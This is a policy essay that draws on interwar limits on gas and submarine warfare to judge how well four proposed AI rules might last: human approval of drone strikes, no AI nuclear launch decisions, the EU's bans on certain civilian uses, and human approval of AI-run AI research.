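Judging by the interwar cases, a use limit is most likely to last if obeying it requires little sacrifice, both sides understand where the line is, and an offender would face retaliation it fears. The table applies these conditions to four rules on AI. It also covers whether outsiders would notice a breach, how well each rule suits the habits of the people who must obey it, and how fast they could drop it. The ratings are inferences from the history, and several could reasonably be different. The sacrifice required deserves the most weight because it explained more of the interwar outcomes than any other factor.

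| | A person approves each strike | No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | Bans on civilian practices, as in the EU | No AI-run AI research without human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of obeying | High where the enemy jams radio links | Low, since no government is known to want such a system | Low for most firms, higher for police | High for a developer in a close race |
| Clarity of the line | Fair, but "approval" may mean a judgement or a glance | Clear for the launch order, unclear for warnings and advice | Mixed, with long definitions and exceptions | Poor, because helping a researcher shades into replacing one |
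| Would others see a breach? | Rarely, and only afterwards | Probably not before a launch | Often, if victims or staff complain | Unlikely from outside |
| Can the injured side reply in kind? | Yes, if it has similar weapons | Yes, but it would increase its own danger | No, it must go to a regulator or court | Rivals can, but this speeds up the race |
| Fit with users' habits | Good, though weakening | Very good | Good for most firms | Poor, since developers already rely on AI for research |
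| Time needed to drop it | A software update | Short, once warning and launch systems are connected | A day for a firm, much longer for lawmakers | A change of permissions |
| Closest precedent | Submarine rules | Gas ban | Gas ban in cost, but with courts | Submarine rules |

### Human approval of each strike

Suppose two armies at war have agreed that a person must approve each target before a weapon attacks it. A drone pilot can do this by watching the drone's video and confirming the target by radio. But the enemy can block the radio link with noise (*jamming*).

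Jamming is routine in Ukraine. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), which summarises a report in that magazine, says that jamming brings down at least half of the small drones that pilots fly by video. In November 2025 Reuters quoted a Ukrainian pilot who had attacked what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. He said he could not have hit it without AI guidance.

The gain from such guidance is large. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the American research institute CSIS, reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone attacks from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. One or two drones could often achieve what had taken eight or nine. The study drew on interviews with soldiers and with manufacturers, who have an interest in high figures, but even half that improvement would matter to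 an army short of people and equipment.

The parallel with Article 22 is an inference, but it is close, because both rules oblige the attacker to do what the enemy is best prepared to exploit. To put a merchant crew in a place of safety, a submarine had to surface and lose the concealment that protected it. To obtain approval, a drone has to keep open a radio link that the enemy can attack.

How much the rule reduces the military benefit of AI guidance depends on when the person must approve the attack. CSIS found that drones in combat could recognise a target and lock on to it from about a kilometre away on average, and from up to two kilometres in good conditions. If a pilot may approve the target at that point and let the drone finish the attack alone, the army keeps much of the benefit.

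Suppose an army sends 100 drones against a column of vehicles. Sixty pilots choose a target before jamming cuts the link, and the other forty lose contact before they can choose. Under the rule, the first sixty drones may continue, but the other forty must abandon the attack, even if their software could find a tank without help. The enemy can force more drones to abandon the attack by placing its jammers farther from the vehicles. Merchant ships put similar pressure on submarines by arming themselves and reporting sightings by radio.

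A stricter rule would require that a person be able to stop the attack until the moment of impact. All 100 drones would then have to abort whenever jamming cut the link. This rule would protect civilians better, because a pilot could still call off the attack if a bus drove into view. It is also the rule an army under pressure would be most likely to drop.

Approval also takes time. Ukrainian and Russian troops launch thousands of drones a day, according to AsiaOne's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026). Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, said Ukraine keeps a human in the loop for combat decisions, but that AI systems could eventually become faster than people, who would then slow decisions down. An operator watching a single drone may need only a few seconds to approve an attack, but an operator responsible for fifty drones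 that arrive together must either delay most of the attacks or approve them almost without looking.

Operators who approve without looking would obey the letter of the rule but defeat its purpose. *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’* (2026), an Al Jazeera report republished by Dominican Republic Post, quotes Marina Miron, a researcher at King's College London, as saying that commanders under time pressure "often do as AI suggests". She also said that outsiders could not find out how far Russian and Ukrainian claims of human control were true.

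The same report describes a Russian drone that exploded at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians. The New York Times had identified the attack as Russia's first recorded use of a fully autonomous attack drone. Ukrainian officials who examined the wreckage found a small commercial computer made by Nvidia in place of an antenna. The drone had probably been searching for propane tanks.

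No treaty required a person to approve that attack, but the wreckage helps show whether investigators could detect a breach if one did. Without an antenna, no pilot could have approved the target by radio during the flight. But someone may have chosen that petrol station before launch, and some versions of the rule would allow that. An army that wanted to hide a breach could also fit an antenna and leave it unused.

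The threat of retaliation in kind would probably do little to protect the rule. Each army gains from its own autonomous drones whatever the other does, so retaliation may hurt the offender less than breaking the rule helped it. The side with fewer soldiers would give up the most by following the rule. CSIS reports that Ukrainian officials want machines to replace people in direct combat, and calls this "an existential necessity" because Russia has far more troops. France defended submarines on similar grounds in 1921, arguing that they were the weapon of countries that could not afford a large navy.

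An army that decided to break the rule could do so quickly. Ukrainian companies sell guidance software in separate modules, on compact chips that fit many kinds of drone. An army could install permitted guidance throughout its forces and add automatic target selection later. Untested software might work poorly at first, as American torpedoes did in 1941, but the army could fix it much faster than a navy could redesign a torpedo.

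If Germany's submarine orders are a guide, an army would abandon the rule in stages. It might first waive approval where jamming is heavy, then for attacks on vehicles behind the front, and finally for anything in a declared zone. Each exemption would look like a small adjustment to what the enemy was already doing.

### Commanders who want control

The strike rule differs from the submarine rules because most commanders want to decide what their weapons hit, whereas submarine captains did not want to surface beside merchant ships. A drone that picks the wrong target wastes its explosive and may kill the army's own soldiers. On this view, the strike rule requires what armies would do anyway, so it has more in common with the ban on gas, a weapon many officers disliked.

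Valle (2026) writes in the Norwegian news report *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily. Developers told Forbes that their AI drones hit their targets 80 per cent of the time. But the commander of Typhoon, a Ukrainian drone unit, reported mixed results, and Euromaidan Press concluded that human pilots were still better. The Ukrainian forces that CSIS studied left decisions to attack with people and let operators override the machine.

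This preference, however, partly reflects the limits of the technology. CSIS found that AI was not yet good enough for full autonomy, citing problems with bad weather, fast-moving targets and camouflage. Commanders may trust the machines more as these problems shrink. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, thinks hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones could plausibly be fighting within a few years, and fears that battlefield incentives will push human targeting decisions aside. In November, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that, according to activists, armies had so far used such drones in some instances but not widely.

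Peacetime habits are also weak evidence of behavior in a long war. In its 1939 doctrine, the US Navy told submarine captains to leave most merchant ships alone, but it reversed that policy within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Moreover, commanders want control over results, which does not always require them to approve each strike. An officer can decide where a group of drones will search, for how long and for what kinds of vehicle, and be content to let them select targets among the vehicles they find. Armies would give up much less under a rule that required only those decisions than under one that required approval of every target, and such a rule would be more like the gas ban. It would also permit much of what supporters of human approval want to prevent.

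### Decisions to launch nuclear weapons

Of the four AI limits, a ban on letting AI make nuclear launch decisions is closest to the gas ban. A leader who let a machine decide would give up a power that governments guard closely. During the Second World War, governments moved authority over gas to the head of government for a similar reason. Few states have nuclear weapons, so only a few would need to agree to the ban. A single crew should also not be able to break it by accident.

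Its weakest point is still the line between deciding and advising. In a February 2023 declaration, the United States repeated its promise to keep people involved in both. Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, considers such promises difficult or even impossible to verify, but thinks they can help because influential governments may gradually persuade others to treat some conduct as unacceptable. A promise that covers advising as well as deciding would be harder to keep, since armed forces have good reasons to let computers sort data from satellites and radars.

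This rule depends mainly on each government's own wish to keep the decision to launch, rather than on the fear of retaliation in kind that supported the gas ban. A government that discovered a rival's automated launch system could build one too, but it would then face two machines that might start a nuclear war by mistake.

That wish could weaken in a crisis. Péczeli points out that hypersonic weapons, which fly very fast on unpredictable paths, leave leaders less time to decide. A government that expected a first strike to kill its leaders might come to see automatic retaliation as its only deterrent. British planners similarly changed their minds about gas in 1940, when they expected an invasion.

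### Forbidden civilian practices

Most companies give up little under the EU's bans. An employer can manage without software that reads its workers' emotions, and few respectable businesses depend on "nudification" apps. Where public authorities would have to give up more, lawmakers wrote exceptions for the police and the armed forces, much as Britain tried to exempt police bombing from the ban it proposed in 1933. The exception for police face recognition, unlike Britain's, requires outside approval.

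Some violations are easier to detect than others. A woman who finds a fabricated sexual image of herself knows that somebody has broken the rule, but a worker whose employer secretly scores his facial expressions may never find out unless a colleague or the supplier tells him.

Such bans also avoid much of the pressure that broke the wartime rules. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) judge that nationally enforced standards are promising for governing how people use AI, but less workable where countries compete by lowering them. A government might worry about falling behind its rivals if it banned a profitable general use of AI, but it does not fall behind by fining the maker of a nudification app.

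### AI systems that do AI research

A rule that AI systems may not improve themselves without human approval has most of the weaknesses of Article 22. A developer that obeyed while its competitors did not could lose its lead, and would have no other way to make up the lost speed. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

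Retaliating in kind is a poor way to enforce this rule. If one developer automates its research, its rivals can do the same, but that gives every developer faster research and less supervision. It does not harm the offender as gas would have harmed a country that used it first. Retaliation may also come too late if the offender has already gained a long lead.

Fujimoto and Benz describe a harsher form of deterrence, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states would sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI. A threat of sabotage might frighten an offender more than a threat to copy it. But a state would have to discover the forbidden research in time and be sure what it had found. An attack on the wrong data centre could start the conflict that the rule was meant to prevent.

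Two things favour this rule. The most advanced work is expensive, so only a limited number of developers have to obey the rule. Those developers also have their own reason to keep people in charge, because a company that cannot follow its AI systems' research may lose control of the result. But they disagree about how dangerous the research is, so some feel this reason more strongly than others.

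### Simple lines, first-use promises and exceptions

Complete bans have usually survived war better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, but a simple ban can still have a loophole. The 1899 gas ban covered only projectiles, so its wording technically allowed Germany to release chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915, as Lamberth and Scharre note. Similarly, a rule against one AI technique for selecting targets would encourage armies to use another.

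A rule of "no AI" would fail for a different reason. Lamberth and Scharre observe that people disagree about which software counts as AI, whereas everyone knew what gas was. The ban on blinding lasers is a better model. It forbids lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently but doesn't limit how powerful lasers can be, and it has held so far.

The International Committee of the Red Cross's proposed ban on using autonomous weapons to target people has similar advantages. It specifies the prohibited act and leaves other targets open. This suggests it is more likely to last than a rule requiring approval of every strike, although it would still hamper armies that use drones against infantry.

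Lamberth and Scharre note that governments may find it easier to ban a weapon before their forces rely on it. This is a reason to set rules on autonomous attacks against people early, since with each year of war armies gain more drones, training and tactics that such rules would make useless.

Governments could also copy the reservations to the Geneva Protocol and promise only not to use a weapon first. Péczeli suggests a similar promise for cyber attacks on nuclear command systems. States would promise not to carry them out, and any state that broke the promise could expect a response in kind. She concedes that the promise would be hard to verify.

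A first-use promise suits some AI rules better than others:

- *Strikes.* The promise would let each army keep autonomous weapons ready as a deterrent. But neither side could easily prove who had first attacked without approval, so both could claim to be replying.
- *Nuclear launches.* A state gains nothing from the right to automate its launches after a rival has done so. An unconditional promise costs it no useful means of retaliation.
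- *AI research.* One breach would release every developer at once, and the rule would disappear when people most needed it.

Exceptions need equal care. A clause that waived approval when jamming cut the link would in effect cancel the strike rule, because jamming is everywhere at the front. An exception for a ship's defences against incoming missiles would be much safer, because the target is an object, the ship's position is known and no crew has time to approve each shot. Negotiators should also define their main terms, however obvious they seem, to avoid another dispute like the one over armed merchant ships.

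### Notice periods and accidents

A notice period helps most when the next step is slow. Linton Brooks, a former head of the US nuclear weapons agency, proposed that the United States and Russia exchange plans for their missile defences covering, for example, ten years, and give perhaps three years' notice before changing them (Péczeli recounts the proposal). Missile interceptors take years to build and deploy, so a rival could check whether construction matched the plan.

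A notice period for the strike rule would be hard to enforce unless manufacturers built the approval step into the hardware. For AI research, developers could promise to give one another, say, 90 days' notice before removing human approval from any part of the work. The promise would have some value in peacetime, when a developer that broke it would lose the trust of regulators and partners.

States can also stop cooperating without formally leaving a treaty. In February 2023, after halting inspections, Russia suspended its participation in New START, its treaty with the United States on nuclear warheads. Both countries said they would still respect the numerical limits, but Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing dual-use technologies* that it became harder to confirm that they did.

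Accidents should have their own procedure, because autonomous systems will make mistakes that look deliberate. Interwar and wartime cases suggest three steps. First, the state responsible would report the accident at once through an agreed channel, as the Allied commander at Anzio did when he told his German counterpart about the escaping gas. Second, it would hand over evidence, such as the weapon's records. Third, the injured state would wait a fixed time before replying, long enough for an examination like the post-mortems that prevented a German gas attack after the bombing of Kassel.

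Rules for machines at sea could prevent some accidents. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that governments agree on how uncrewed ships should signal that they are about to use more force, so that a human captain can recognise the warning. Such rules would not restrain a government that wanted an excuse to escalate, as Churchill may have when stray bombs fell on London in 1940.

Governments must also choose between a treaty and a less formal promise. Péczeli finds that treaties make it easier to carry out inspections and settle disputes, while informal promises are quicker to agree and revise but easier to abandon. A promise about nuclear launches may work informally, since governments already want to keep it. A rule that requires its parties to give up more needs all the support a treaty can provide.

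### Adding limits on possession or chips

Several scholars doubt that rules on use can work alone. Emery-Xu and colleagues find only one multilateral arrangement with a strong record of governing powerful military technologies. It combines *non-proliferation*, which stops a technology from spreading to more states, with norms about how its owners may use it. They call this combination "NPT+", after the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and think it may be the necessary foundation for governing AI.

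They also see that it might work less well for AI than for nuclear weapons, because software and data are easy to copy and ordinary people use AI on ordinary devices. They therefore consider two alternatives: verified limits on both development and use, and a single international organisation that controls the most advanced systems. They conclude that it is too soon to say which is most feasible.

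Wasil and colleagues reach a similar view by comparing arms agreements. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, but they could not guarantee compliance. Syria used chemical weapons and obstructed the inspectors, though other members had grounds to suspend some of its rights. Wasil and colleagues expect that any international agreement on AI will need effective verification.

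Péczeli, by contrast, argues that governments should limit the most destabilising applications of new technologies rather than their development, because the great powers will compete to develop them regardless. Her approach would restrict governments less, which makes agreement more likely, but it relies on promises about use, which are the hardest to check.

The interwar record does not settle the dispute, and it contains two warnings about pairing limits on use with limits on possession. First, the London treaty of 1930 paired its submarine rules with caps on submarines, but the caps left each navy plenty of submarines to break the rules with. A cap protects a limit on use only if it leaves a party too little to gain from breaking that limit. Second, a ban on possessing a weapon such as gas removes the threat of retaliation in kind, so it needs inspection or some other penalty in its place.

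Pairing would also help some AI rules much more than others. Compute limits would barely affect the strike rule, because Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets and run them on cheap chips. But automated AI research would probably need many advanced chips to run the AI researchers and their experiments. A limit on those chips could slow a developer that secretly abandoned human approval.

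Lamberth and Scharre explain that such a limit could work even if some evaded it, because a cheat would need a great deal of computing power to benefit. More efficient training would weaken this protection, as it would for any compute limit. They add that governments might have to control exports of trained models as well as chips, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

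### Where the comparison with the interwar rules is weak

Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led nuclear weapons development, and Fujimoto and Benz warn that companies may give too little weight to national interests. This difference matters little for strikes and nuclear launches, because armed forces decide how to use the systems they buy. It matters a great deal for AI research, where the companies themselves are the users. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that self-regulation and professional norms are not enough when a company can gain more from a risky action than it would lose in reputation. Governments would have to turn an international promise into domestic law, as they did for chemical companies under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

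AI is also used constantly in peacetime, while the rules on gas and submarines mostly came into play only in war. Constant use will produce more breaches, and a government may grow used to ignoring them. But it also lets governments correct badly worded rules, learn how rivals interpret them and answer small breaches with small penalties before anybody's survival is at stake. Britain and France could enforce the submarine rules in 1937 largely because they were at peace with Italy. The AI rules that apply every day may therefore hold up better than Article 22 did, but the strike rule will not be fully tested until there is a war.

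Software spreads in a way that gas factories and submarines could not. After Meta restricted access to its language model LLaMA in 2023, somebody leaked it on a public forum. Open versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and its image generator DALL·E appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals (Lamberth and Scharre). A limit on use can survive copying because it binds the user and does not depend on keeping the model scarce. But each copy may add another user who has to obey. That is a strong objection to use limits for drones and image generators but a weak one for nuclear launches, because copying a model does not give anyone a missile.

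No authority could compel Germany or the United States to obey Article 22 during the war, but European regulators can fine a company that breaks the EU's bans, and courts can enforce the fine. The failure of the submarine rules is therefore poor evidence that the EU's bans will fail. Courts are much less effective against an army at war or a government that controls the evidence.

AI also changes faster than diplomats negotiate, as Fujimoto and Benz stress. Interwar governments had a milder form of this problem. Lamberth and Scharre count more than 15 meetings on arms control among the leading powers between 1868 and 1938, and several of the resulting rules rested on wrong guesses about aircraft and submarines. They add that the rules failed because of how the weapons worked in war, not because governments were unable to define a submarine or spare civilian industry. Negotiators can reduce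 the danger of wrong guesses by writing rules that describe an act and reviewing them regularly, but they cannot know in advance how much governments will give up by following a rule.

Three cases from one period are a small basis for judging four rules about a different technology. The same few governments appear in all three, and the conditions in the table come partly from the cases they are supposed to explain. Morrow's 48 wars and the longer history of weapons bans support the importance of reciprocity and of what a state gives up by complying, but neither includes a rule about software. The evidence can justify more worry about the strike and research rules than about the nuclear one, but not an estimate of how likely any of them is to hold.
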